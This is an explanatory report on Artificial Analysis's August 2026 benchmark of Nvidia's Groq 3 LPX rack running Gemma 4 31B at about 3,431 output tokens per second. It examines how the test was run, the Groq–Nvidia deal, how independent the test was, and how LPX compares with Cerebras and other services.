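# The Artificial Analysis speed test of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, August 2026

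## What was tested, and why does output speed matter?

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and the services that run them, tested Google's language model Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX, a rack-sized machine that Nvidia sells for running AI models quickly. The median speed was 3,431 output tokens per second. Nvidia (2026) announced the result, rounded to 3,400, at the Hot Chips conference on 24 August 2026, and also announced that the rack had entered full production.

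Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Leading models in autumn 2026 typically wrote 50 to 70 tokens per second for a user, so the measured speed is far above what users ordinarily see. Artificial Analysis measured it with an input of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Nvidia's announcement also claimed that LPX lets AI agents finish tasks such as coding "in minutes versus hours". Whether this speed can support that claim depends on how the time between a request and the finished work is spent.

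### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer tells an AI coding tool, "The sign-up form accepts empty email addresses. Fix it and add a test." That is about 20 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tool sends the request to the model with standing instructions and the form's source file, which might bring the input to 3,000 tokens. The context length is the number of tokens the model has to take into account.

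The model first processes the whole input, a stage called prefill. The chips can process the input tokens in parallel because all of them are available from the start. Prefill makes up much of the time to first token, the wait between sending the request and receiving the first token of the reply.

The model then writes its output in a stage called decode. Tokens are much harder to generate in parallel here because each one depends on those before it, so a 300-token reply ordinarily takes 300 passes through the model. Output speed is the rate of this stage, and the figure of 3,431 tokens per second excludes the wait for the first token.

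To avoid reprocessing the programmer's file for every new token, the model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache. The letters stand for "key" and "value", two lists of numbers that each attention layer (a part of the model that relates tokens to one another) computes for every token. To produce the next token, the layer compares a third list, the "query", with the stored keys to give each earlier token a weight. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its token's weight. If the next token is part of the email field's name, the places in the file where that name occurs would tend to get a lot of weight.

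The cache saves recomputation, but the chips still have to read the cache, which grows with the context. With 100,000 input tokens, the chips must read 100,000 keys and values for each output token in a layer that covers the full context. The same output speed is therefore normally harder to reach on a long input than on a short one.

The time for a complete reply is then:

reply time = time to first token + (output tokens ÷ output speed)

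For the 300-token fix, decode takes 5 seconds at 60 tokens per second and less than a tenth of a second at 3,431. That is a modest improvement for someone who then has to read the code. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) likewise says that 100 tokens per second is fast enough for human readers, but would be "glacial" for AI agents in constant communication with one another.

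Much of what models now write has no human reader. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and all of it has to go through decode. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* page, the model takes 34.73 seconds to reach the first token of its answer on Google's own service with reasoning on, compared with a median of 3.56 seconds across providers with reasoning off. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of services, but most of the gap is presumably time spent generating reasoning text that the programmer may never read.

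Agentic coding multiplies the effect. In the example, the model might ask the tool to open a second file, write a change, have the tool run the tests, find that one fails and try again. Nvidia explains in its technical post on the benchmark that each turn's output is added to the context for every later turn, and that the context can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens in a session of hundreds of turns. The 100,000-token input is therefore a reasonable approximation of an agent's context partway through a job, and a much better one than the 20 tokens the programmer typed.

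Nvidia gives the example of a turn in which the agent generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning and output. Decode takes about 1.5 seconds at the LPX speed and 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Nvidia puts today's popular agentic tools closer to 60 tokens per second, at which decode would take 83 seconds. Forty such turns would take about 56 minutes of decode at 60 tokens per second and just under one minute on LPX. Calculations like this can produce "minutes versus hours", but they count only decode. Faster decode doesn't shorten other steps, such as running the test suite for the sign-up form.

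### Speed for one user and output for many

Nvidia calls the output speed that one user receives "interactivity". Operators also care about throughput, the number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users together. A system can be very good at one and mediocre at the other.

The reason is that, to produce a token, chips have to fetch the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, from memory. One round of fetching yields one token if the programmer with the sign-up form is alone on the machine. When 50 people are waiting for replies, the operator can put their requests in a batch, so that the same round yields a token for each of them. The round takes longer because there is more arithmetic to do and each user has a separate KV cache to read, but not 50 times longer.

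As an invented example, suppose a round takes 10 milliseconds for one user and 20 milliseconds for a batch of 50. The lone user gets 100 tokens per second, which is also the machine's entire output. In the batch, each user gets 50 tokens per second, but the machine produces 2,500. An operator who sells tokens by the million will want the batch, even though every programmer in it waits twice as long.

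Prioritizing speed means giving up most of that saving. Nvidia acknowledges in its technical post that the highest interactivity requires very small batches, and at that size chips can lose more time coordinating with one another than they save by sharing the work. LPX is meant to overcome the coordination problem in particular.

Artificial Analysis tests the two goals separately. Its AA-AgentPerf benchmark measures total throughput per megawatt of power. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October 2026 that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of graphics processors (GPUs), delivered up to about 5.7 times as much throughput per megawatt as the GB300 NVL72, another Nvidia rack. The Gemma test on LPX measured the speed for one user. In *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, Wheatley (2026) repeats Nvidia's statement that LPX will help eliminate the tradeoff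 between throughput and response time, and presents the Artificial Analysis speed figure as support. But showing that the tradeoff is gone would also require knowing how many users the rack can serve at that speed.

### Artificial Analysis, Groq and Nvidia

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog about language models, describes Artificial Analysis as an independent benchmarking company. Its subjects include models, the services that host them, agents and hardware. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by the company, says that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google have cited the company's results when releasing models. Artificial Analysis supplied the benchmark for the LPX test, and Nvidia supplied the machine, which was in Nvidia's own data centers.

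Groq, a company founded in 2016, designed the chip's underlying technology. It built a chip for inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training one), which it called a language processing unit, or LPU. It also rents access to models on those chips through its own cloud service. Groq is unrelated to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceX.

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive license to its inference technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff would move to Nvidia. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, and its cloud would keep running. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* gives a lower figure of $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion due within a year.

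Legally, the deal was a license plus a round of hiring. The annual report specifies that Nvidia bought no shares in Groq, no existing products and no customer contracts. Many people still call it an acquisition. In a March letter to Nvidia's chief executive, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) said that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". They argue that a non-exclusive license is worth much less to any other company once the people who would have improved the design work for Nvidia. They also suspect that Nvidia chose this structure to avoid the review that antitrust regulators normally carry out before a merger.

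Nvidia's accounts give the senators some support. The company recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology that Groq had already developed and $14.4 billion, about 85%, as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. It attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the licensed technology. Paying mostly for people and their future work looks much more like buying a chip-design business than licensing patents.

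Nvidia presented the first product, the Groq 3 chip, in March 2026, soon after the deal. Techzine reasonably assumes that most of the development happened before the deal. Groq itself has become a cloud company. In June 2026, Groq (2026) announced $650 million in new capital and reported that it had 13 data centers and more than five million developers using its service. It plans to install LPX racks, which are Nvidia hardware derived from Groq's own design. Nebius, another cloud company, is the first to adopt the rack.

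### The model and the machine

Google released Gemma 4 31B on 2 April 2026 as an open-weights model under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone may download its parameters and run it, including commercially. It has 30.7 billion parameters and is "dense", meaning that it uses all of them for every token. Many larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gemma 4 31B accepts up to 256,000 tokens of context, so the 100,000-token test was well within its limit.

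Nvidia fairly calls Gemma 4 31B an "open source agentic model", but it isn't a strong one by the standards of late 2026. Artificial Analysis combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score, its Intelligence Index. *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B* and *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, both from Artificial Analysis, give scores on closely related versions of the index, all from the 4.3 series, along with the speeds at which ordinary services run the models. The table shows each model's best score and highest speed, which may come from different settings. The speeds exclude the wait for the first token.

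| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index (4.3 series) | Output speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51 | 57 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceX | 44 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 19 | 35 |

Gemma scores 4 on the newer version 5 of the index, where the median for open models of similar size is 10. Version 5 replaces several tests and gives coding a quarter of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Gemma is near the bottom on both, but its drop from 19 to 4 doesn't mean that the model got worse.

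Size is only part of the explanation. A week before the LPX announcement, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a slightly smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had scored 52 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. That score came from a version older than the 4.3 series, so it doesn't belong in the table. A programmer who wanted the sign-up form fixed properly would have had better models to choose from, even among small ones. Model quality matters little for a speed test, because the work of producing a token depends on the model's size and structure and hardly at all on the token's quality. It matters a great deal for the claim about finished coding tasks, since a weak model may need more attempts or never complete the task.

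The machine that ran Gemma is a rack of up to 256 LP30 chips, the LPU generation that Nvidia also calls Groq 3. Each chip has half a gigabyte of SRAM, a small and very fast kind of memory on the chip itself, so a full rack has 128 GB. At two bytes each, Gemma's parameters would take up about 61 GB, so the whole model fits in one rack with room left for a KV cache. A model with a trillion parameters would not fit. Nvidia intends LPX to work beside Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, whose GPUs have far more memory, and its technical post describes several ways to divide the work between them. In the simplest, the GPUs do the prefill and hand over the KV cache, and LPX does all of the decode. The GPU rack would process the programmer's request and the source file, and the LPX rack would write the fix.

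## How did Artificial Analysis measure the speed?

Artificial Analysis sent requests one at a time to a private copy of Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's machine, timed the tokens that came back and took the median speed. Nvidia's announcement omitted most of the test conditions. Several come only from the trade press, chiefly Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*.

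### Fifty requests to a private endpoint

Artificial Analysis measured the speed on a private, pre-release endpoint. An endpoint is a hosted copy of a model that programs can reach over the internet. Anyone with an account can use a public endpoint, and many customers usually share it, but signing up for an account would not have given access to this one. StorageReview dates the measurement to 21 August 2026, the Friday before the announcement.

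According to Nvidia, Artificial Analysis used its standard test suite, which has versions with about 10,000 and about 100,000 input tokens. Each prompt combines a long text with a task. Artificial Analysis switched to more varied prompts in March 2026 because some systems write certain kinds of text faster than others. One cause is speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute proposes several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. The proposals are right more often when the text is predictable, so a test full of repetitive code would make such a system look faster than a test with mixed tasks would.

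The testing program waited for each full reply before sending the next request, which testers call a concurrency of one. Tom's Hardware reports that the 100,000-token comparison used 50 requests. It also describes the task as a reasoning workload, so Gemma presumably wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Artificial Analysis also ran the 10,000-token version on the same system to check whether the speed was similar on a shorter input. It is unclear whether that run also used 50 requests.

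The published speeds are medians. A median suits network measurements because one stalled reply barely changes it, but for the same reason it doesn't show how often replies stall, and Nvidia published no range alongside it. StorageReview describes an Artificial Analysis chart with a speed of 3,401 tokens per second, while Nvidia's technical post gives 3,431. The difference is less than 1% and could come from a second run or a misprint.

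### Where the machine was

Although Nvidia places the machine in its own data centers, Tom's Hardware reports that the endpoint was "served through Google Cloud".

Both could be true if Nvidia kept the rack in its own building and let requests reach it through a gateway on Google's cloud. The mention of Google might instead refer to the tester's end of the connection. Artificial Analysis runs its testing program on Google Cloud, in the us-central1 region, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Someone could easily have mistaken a note about this on a slide or chart for a statement about the endpoint. The sources don't settle the matter, although Nvidia is the better authority on where its own machine was.

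The distance between the machine and the tester makes almost no difference to the output speed. If data takes 20 milliseconds to travel between them, every token, including the first, arrives 20 milliseconds late, so the gaps between tokens stay the same. At 3,431 tokens per second, those gaps average about 0.3 milliseconds. Distance does lengthen the time to first token, and Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its choice of region may favor some providers on that measure.

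### When the clock started

In July 2026, a month before the test, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defined output speed as the average number of tokens received per second "after the first token is received". The company had used essentially the same definition in March, in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard*, where the clock started with the first chunk. (Services often send several tokens together in a chunk.) For a long reply, the definition amounts to:

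output speed = output tokens ÷ (arrival of last token − arrival of first token)

On 3 November 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the definition. Output speed now covers the whole request, including the wait for the first token:

output speed = output tokens ÷ (arrival of last token − sending of request)

The August figures almost certainly follow the older definition. Nvidia doesn't give the formula in its technical post, but the test took place more than two months before the change. Nvidia also uses the figure as a decode rate in its example of a 5,000-token turn, with no allowance for a wait.

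The change affects fast systems much more than slow ones. Suppose the same 5,000-token turn starts with a 2-second wait for the first token. Under the new definition, a service that decodes at 60 tokens per second drops only to about 59, while LPX drops from 3,431 to about 1,450 because the wait is longer than the decoding.

The 2-second figure is hypothetical, and Nvidia's post doesn't include a time to first token for the test. But the August result and the speeds on the Artificial Analysis website today are different quantities, and comparing them directly favors LPX.

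When a service returns a model's reasoning, Artificial Analysis treats the first reasoning token as the first token of the reply. Under the older definition, the reasoning therefore counts toward output speed, even though the programmer experiences it as waiting. Artificial Analysis measures that wait separately as the time to first answer token, which runs until the reasoning is over.

Nvidia hasn't specified whether GPUs did the prefill in this test. Under the older definition, the answer makes no difference to the 3,431.

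### Which tokens Artificial Analysis counted

Different models split text into tokens differently, so a speed in tokens per second depends on which tokenizer is used to count them. For the August figures, Artificial Analysis used OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer. At the time, it expressed all its speeds in OpenAI tokens so that readers could compare models.

The reported speed is therefore converted from Gemma's own tokens to OpenAI's. For example, if Gemma writes a reply of 1,100 of its own tokens in 0.3 seconds, and OpenAI's tokenizer splits the same text into 1,000 tokens, the machine has generated about 3,670 tokens per second, but the reported speed is about 3,330. Gemma's real ratio could be higher or lower, and it will vary with the text. The 3,431 figure is best read as writing speed in a standard unit, like typing speed measured in five-letter words, and is only roughly the number of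 tokens the chips generated each second.

The choice of tokenizer hardly affects comparisons among services that all run Gemma 4 31B, because they all write similar text and the same conversion applies to each. It can matter when someone compares the August result with a chip maker's own figures, which may be in the model's native tokens. It also affects comparisons with newer results, because in its November update Artificial Analysis replaced o200k_base with the counts that each provider reports, which are normally native tokens.

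### How the test differed from the company's usual ones

Artificial Analysis intends its speed test results to represent the performance customers get in practice. The company wrote in its July methodology that the results "are not intended to represent the maximum possible performance" of any hardware.

The LPX test does not fit that principle well. As Tom's Hardware points out, serving one request at a time produces the highest speed per user the hardware can reach. No customers had access to the endpoint, so the test could not measure customer experience.

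Testing at a concurrency of one was fairly ordinary in itself. As of March, Artificial Analysis tested public endpoints with single requests eight times a day and with parallel requests only twice a day. But a single request to a public endpoint arrives alongside other users' requests, and the operator will often process them in a batch. On a private endpoint, the tester's request is presumably the only one, so the same procedure can put a machine under a very different load.

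The usual tests also run for longer. Before November, the headline speed of a public endpoint was the median over the previous 72 hours, covering about 24 rounds at eight a day, spread across day and night. For LPX, the only reported date is 21 August. Fifty requests are plenty for a stable median if the machine behaves consistently, but they can't show how it performs under heavy traffic.

Since November, the gap between the LPX procedure and the standard one has widened. Artificial Analysis now measures every workload under concurrent load, to reflect how endpoints perform in production. It has also added multi-turn agentic tasks that use tools, and it now counts a request that fails on the provider's side as a speed of zero. A repeat of the LPX test under these rules would probably give a lower result, even with the same hardware and software.

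Artificial Analysis also bars providers in its public listings from sending its test requests to dedicated hardware or processing them in smaller batches than ordinary customers' requests. A provider that used dedicated hardware for the tests could lose its place in the listings. These terms cover serverless endpoints, where customers pay only for what they use. Nvidia's private endpoint wasn't serverless, so the terms didn't apply to it.

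Artificial Analysis does have a load test for whole machines, described in its *System & Hardware Benchmarking Methodology*. The test starts with one request at a time for three minutes. It then runs 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 requests at once, and after that adds 64 more in each phase until the machine's total output stops rising. Each request has 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The results show how much speed each user loses as others join.

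The LPX test resembles the opening phase of that load test, but with a far longer input. It is a reasonable way to measure how fast the machine can write for one person. An operator who buys the rack will also want to know how it performs with 8 or 64 simultaneous requests, which the August test did not measure.

### The check on output quality

A service can gain speed by making the model slightly worse. The most common method is quantization, which stores the model's parameters in fewer bits. If each parameter takes up 8 bits instead of 16, the chips read half as much data per token, but the rounding can make the answers worse. A speed record therefore means little unless someone has also checked the quality of the answers.

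Nvidia says that testing by Artificial Analysis and by Nvidia itself confirmed "no loss of precision or model quality" at both input lengths, but it doesn't name the tests or give any scores.

Nvidia's post doesn't specify the number format used in this test, so "precision" could mean either that the machine kept Gemma's parameters at 16 bits or that it used a smaller format and the answers were just as good. The rack's quoted computing power is for 8-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware assumes 8 bits when it estimates how many chips Gemma needs.

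A later project by Artificial Analysis gives an idea of what a thorough check involves. For Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), published in November, the company ran open-weights models on its own machines and compared commercial endpoints with that reference. It used three kinds of task:

- 500 tasks in which the model has to call software tools correctly, each repeated 3 times
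- 250 scientific reasoning questions, each repeated 10 times
- questions about inputs of roughly 100,000 tokens, each repeated 25 times

Of the 103 commercial endpoints, 24 scored statistically below the reference, meaning they delivered a measurably worse model than the one they advertised. Some providers quantize the model or cap the length of replies, and some have bugs.

The project also shows how hard it is to establish "no loss". Even with all those repeats, the margin of error on the combined score averaged 4.3 points, down from 5.5 in the previous version, which repeated the long-input questions only 10 times. A check can only rule out a loss larger than its margin of error, and nobody has published the margin for LPX. The index doesn't help here, because Gemma 4 31B isn't among its six models.

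Nvidia's statement is still fairly credible. Nvidia names Artificial Analysis as a party to the check, and a company whose business depends on its reputation for accurate measurement would have a strong reason to object if the claim were false. A large drop in quality is unlikely, though a drop of a point or two on a difficult test could have gone unnoticed.

### How independent was the test?

At Hot Chips, Igor Arsovski, Groq's former chief architect and now a vice president at Nvidia, also presented a much higher speed for the same model than Artificial Analysis measured. According to Tom's Hardware, he told the audience that the higher figure was "self-reported" and that the aim was to have independent benchmarks they could trust.

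The benchmark came from Artificial Analysis, so Nvidia couldn't choose a favorable type of text or its own way of counting tokens. But Nvidia did control the machine, the software and the configuration.

It is less clear who chose the model. Nvidia's compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chips, plans what every chip will do at each clock cycle before the model runs. Nvidia must therefore have prepared Gemma for the rack in advance, whoever first suggested it. Gemma was convenient for Nvidia because it is small enough to fit in a single rack, and Nvidia also used it for its own demonstrations.

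Nvidia also controlled how the result was published. It announced the speed in its press release without the test conditions and gave some of them in the technical post. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a live report from Hot Chips, notes that the benchmark came out the day before Nvidia's talk on the chip and that the timing was no coincidence. Artificial Analysis evidently produced at least one chart of the result, which StorageReview describes, but it doesn't seem to have published its own account of the test, with the individual measurements and the details of the quality check. That is a weakness in a test that relies on the tester's independence, and Artificial Analysis could easily fix it by publishing such an account.

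In a January podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the company's founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, discussed how it makes money. Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website", and Cameron said that companies can't pay for better results. Artificial Analysis earns its money from subscriptions to its reports and from private benchmarking. Its benchmarking customers include companies that build AI products and want to understand how those products perform.

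Chip makers are potential customers of Artificial Analysis. Its *Advisory & Custom Benchmarking Services* offers services to "AI platform & technology providers", and its page for enterprises includes hardware in its work. Neither Nvidia nor Artificial Analysis appears to have disclosed whether Nvidia is a customer or paid for the LPX test, and there is no evidence of a payment. The founders' assurance about the website doesn't quite cover this test, because Nvidia published the result and the endpoint was private. A fee wouldn't by itself make the measurement wrong, but readers should know if there was one.

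The ownership of Artificial Analysis raises fewer concerns. All the backers it names are individuals, including former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and AI researcher Andrew Ng. Another is Shawn Wang, known as swyx, who conducted the January interview, so the founders were describing their independence to one of their own investors. On the page that names the backers, Nvidia appears only as one of many organizations that publicly refer to Artificial Analysis's work.

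Hill-Smith said in the interview that when an AI company provides a private endpoint for a test, the model behind it may differ from the one the public gets later. To address this, Artificial Analysis opens accounts under other names and runs the same tests as an ordinary customer, and it tells the companies that it does so. It could not do this for LPX in August because no one was selling access. Nebius plans to offer LPX through its Token Factory service, and Artificial Analysis could then repeat the measurement from an anonymous account.

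## How fast was LPX, and how did it rank against other systems?

LPX generated a median of 3,431 output tokens per second on the 100,000-token input and 3,382 on the 10,000-token input. The next-fastest public endpoint reached 870 on the longer input, according to Tom's Hardware, which makes LPX 3.9 times as fast. Nvidia rounds that to 4. The slower endpoint almost certainly belongs to Cerebras, a California company that builds each of its AI chips from an entire silicon wafer.

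### The results

The table compares services running Gemma 4 31B. Artificial Analysis measured all the speeds, but over about three months. The LPX speeds come from Nvidia's technical post, and Cerebras (2026) published the 1,851 figure when it launched the model. The speeds for the other named services come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, the Japanese version of its list of public services, with data from about late September.

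| System | Access | Input tokens | Output tokens per second | Date (2026) | LPX speed ÷ this speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX | Private | 100,000 | 3,431 | August | – |
| Runner-up, almost certainly Cerebras | Public | 100,000 | 870 | August | 3.9 |
| Groq 3 LPX | Private | 10,000 | 3,382 | August | – |
| Cerebras | Public | Probably 10,000 | 1,851 | June | 1.8 |
| SambaNova | Public | 10,000 | 488 | September | 6.9 |
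| Modular | Public | 10,000 | 296 | September | 11 |
| FriendliAI | Public | 10,000 | 139 | September | 24 |
| Parasail | Public | 10,000 | 81 | September | 42 |
| CoreWeave | Public | 10,000 | 64 | September | 53 |
| Six other services | Public | 10,000 | 8 to 55 | September | More than 60 |

Cerebras didn't give the input length for its 1,851 tokens per second. The most likely length is 10,000 tokens, which Artificial Analysis had made the default input length on its website in March 2026. On the 100,000-token input, every public service in the comparison except the runner-up must have been slower than 870 tokens per second.

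The September speeds are approximate. Artificial Analysis lists SambaNova at 488 tokens per second in one part of the page and 543 in another, presumably because it measured them at different times. With reasoning off, it lists SambaNova at only 205 and Modular at 290. The reasoning figures are the better comparison because the LPX test was a reasoning workload. Modular also runs Gemma in NVFP4, a format that stores each parameter in about 4 bits, so some of its speed may come from a reduction in quality. LPX's lead over all these services is large enough that it ranks first despite these differences.

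### Who came second?

Nvidia's announcement refers to the runner-up only as "the nearest alternative platform". ServeTheHome says it "looks to be" a CS-3, the computer that Cerebras builds around its wafer-sized chip.

The dates fit, because LPX was measured on 21 August 2026, while Cerebras was offering Gemma 4 31B on its public cloud. Cerebras introduced it there on 29 June as a limited-time preview, withdrew it from the shared service on 3 September, and now offers it only to customers who arrange a dedicated service. The context limit also fits, because Cerebras allowed paying customers 131,000 tokens, enough for the longer test, while free accounts had only 65,000.

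There is also no other plausible candidate. SambaNova, the fastest public service in September, reached about 500 tokens per second on the 10,000-token input, so it would be very odd for it to reach 870 on an input ten times as long.

Because of the withdrawal, the lists from September onward have SambaNova or Modular in first place. Anyone who looks up the ranking later could wrongly conclude that LPX's nearest rival had always been that slow.

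Some press reports give the runner-up's speed as 882 tokens per second instead of 870. The most likely reason is that Artificial Analysis kept updating its median for public services, so the figure often changed slightly from day to day.

This hardly changes the result. LPX's 3,431 is 3.94 times 870 and 3.89 times 882. Even the 3,401 from the chart that StorageReview describes is 3.86 times 882.

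### The lead depends on the input length

LPX was about four times as fast as the runner-up, Cerebras, on the long input, but probably only 1.8 times as fast on the short one. The gap widened almost entirely because Cerebras slowed down on the long input. Its average time per token rose from 0.54 to 1.15 milliseconds, while LPX stayed at about 0.3 for both lengths.

Some slowdown is normal on longer inputs, because the chips have to read a larger KV cache for every token. LPX was 1.4% faster on the longer input. Extra context can't make the work easier, so the difference is presumably due to chance or to the texts themselves. Nvidia forecasts that LPX will keep its speed with several hundred thousand tokens of context.

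Cerebras's results at the two lengths aren't directly comparable, because the 1,851 figure dates from the launch in June and the 870 figure from August. The service may have had more users by then, and any extra traffic could explain some of the apparent slowdown.

The "4x" in Nvidia's press release depends heavily on the choice of a 100,000-token context. That choice is defensible because coding agents do accumulate contexts of that size. For shorter requests, LPX's lead over Cerebras should be closer to twofold, if these figures are right.

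The time LPX saves over Cerebras is also smaller than the ratio of their speeds suggests. The forty agent turns of 5,000 tokens each would take 56 minutes of decode at 60 tokens per second, just under 4 minutes at Cerebras's 870, and about 1 minute on LPX. A Cerebras customer could therefore already get most of the improvement in August.

Nvidia's press release puts "minutes versus hours" and "4x faster responsiveness" in the same sentence, but the two claims require different comparisons. A fourfold speedup cuts two hours to half an hour at best. Cutting hours to a few minutes requires comparing LPX with an ordinary service.

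### Was it fair to compare a private machine with public services?

LPX handled one request at a time on a private system, while the public services it was compared with were also serving other customers. Tom's Hardware says the results are "not directly comparable" for this reason.

The objection is serious. Cerebras may have been batching the test request with other users' requests, which slows every token, and the rules for public listings barred it from reserving a machine for the test. Nvidia could reserve one, and because its endpoint had no paying customers, it had no commercial reason to trade speed for throughput.

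How much this inflated the ratio depends on how much Cerebras slows down when it serves many people at once. If a Cerebras machine with no other users would have been twice as fast, it would have reached 1,740 tokens per second, and LPX would have been 2.0 times as fast instead of 3.9. Sharing would have to have slowed Cerebras by about 75% to erase LPX's lead.

One figure weakly suggests how much speed Cerebras lost because its machine was busy. In a July guide to applications built with Gemma, Cerebras (2026) gave its speed as about 2,300 tokens per second, 24% more than Artificial Analysis had measured. If a less busy machine accounted for all of this difference, and the same percentage applied to the long input, Cerebras would have reached about 1,080 tokens per second there, and LPX would still have been 3.2 times as fast. But shorter prompts, or counting in Gemma's own tokens, could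 explain the 2,300 just as well.

However, a private endpoint handling one request at a time is the right setup for measuring how fast a machine can generate text for one user. LPX is designed for that purpose, as, largely, are Cerebras' machines. A preview service with few customers may also have been nearly idle for much of the day, which would make the two setups more similar than they sound.

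LPX would also slow down if Nvidia opened it to the public, but it would have to lose three quarters of its speed to match the runner-up.

LPX is therefore very probably the faster machine for one user with a long input. The evidence for "4x" is much weaker. Nvidia's phrase "nearest alternative platform" suggests a comparison of hardware, but 870 is the speed of a service, whose hardware could have run faster. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between two and four.

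Artificial Analysis could settle the hardware question by testing a dedicated Cerebras endpoint. It would need to send the same 100,000-token prompts, one at a time, and check the quality of the answers on both machines. This seems feasible, since Cerebras still offers Gemma 4 31B on dedicated hardware. The test should include the newer CS-4 as well as the CS-3, because a buyer today would be choosing between current machines.

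Customers of a cloud service need a different test, one that compares both machines on public endpoints under ordinary traffic. That test can't be run until Nebius or Groq sells access to Gemma on LPX and Cerebras or another fast rival offers the model publicly again. The two tests could easily give different ratios, because one machine may handle many users much better than the other.

### The 10,996 tokens per second on stage

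At Hot Chips, Nvidia also showed Gemma 4 31B running at 10,996 tokens per second. Igor Arsovski told the audience that this figure was self-reported, so it doesn't belong in the ranking. It is nearly 13 times the runner-up's 870, but Artificial Analysis measured only the 870.

It's unclear whether the 10,996 tokens were all for one user, because neither ServeTheHome nor Tom's Hardware specifies this. ServeTheHome writes that a single rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second on the model, which sounds like the rack's total output. Tom's Hardware mentions the demonstration right after the single-user result and calls it "a higher figure still", which sounds like a speed for one user.

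Tom's Hardware estimates that about 62 chips could hold Gemma's parameters at 8 bits each, so a rack of 256 chips could in theory hold four copies of the model, though with very little memory left for the KV cache. If each copy generated 2,749 tokens per second for a different user, the rack would produce 10,996 tokens per second in total.

A single copy might also reach that speed on a very predictable reply, because speculative decoding, if Nvidia used it, would let the machine accept many tokens at once. Nvidia reports a median of 4,767 tokens per second for the same model on a set of coding questions, well above the Artificial Analysis result, so LPX's speed evidently varies a lot between tests.

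The 10,996 figure seems somewhat more likely to be for one user than a total across users. As a total, it would be only about three times what Artificial Analysis measured for a single user, which would be a strange thing for Nvidia to boast about for a rack of 256 chips. But this is a guess about Nvidia's motives, and Nvidia could settle the question by saying which it meant.

### Earlier speed records

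Cerebras led speed comparisons like this one for most of 2025. In April, it announced a speed of more than 2,600 tokens per second on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and said Artificial Analysis had verified this as 19 times the speed of the fastest GPU service.

In May 2025, Nvidia announced that a server with eight of its Blackwell GPUs had reached 1,038 tokens per second for one user on Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model in the same family. Cerebras responded the same month with 2,522 tokens per second on the same model, 2.4 times as fast, and Artificial Analysis measured both results.

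In August 2025, Cerebras claimed an even higher speed of about 3,000 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025).

| Date | System | Model | Parameters used per token | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Cerebras | Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | More than 2,600 |
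| May 2025 | Nvidia, eight Blackwell GPUs | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 1,038 |
| May 2025 | Cerebras | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 2,522 |
| August 2025 | Cerebras | gpt-oss-120B | About 5 billion | About 3,000 |
| June 2026 | Cerebras | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 1,851 |
| August 2026 | Nvidia, Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 3,431 |

LPX generates only 14% more tokens per second than Cerebras was claiming a year earlier, but that figure badly understates the progress because the older models are mixtures of experts, while Gemma is dense. Each Gemma token uses about six times as many parameters as a token from gpt-oss-120B.

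The LPX test also probably used a much longer input than the older tests. Artificial Analysis used 1,000 input tokens as its default until March 2026, so the 2025 tests most likely used prompts of about that length or shorter. A speed record is hard to interpret without the model and the input length. Nvidia appropriately limits its claim to one model, describing 3,400 tokens per second as the fastest performance ever recorded for Gemma 4 31B.

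### Has anyone answered LPX since August?

Cerebras unveiled a new machine, the CS-4, at the same Hot Chips conference where Nvidia presented LPX. Cerebras advertises it as "The Fastest AI Accelerator in the Industry", but on the same web page it still quotes "1,800+" tokens per second for Gemma, well below LPX. That figure matches the June measurement and almost certainly came from the older CS-3.

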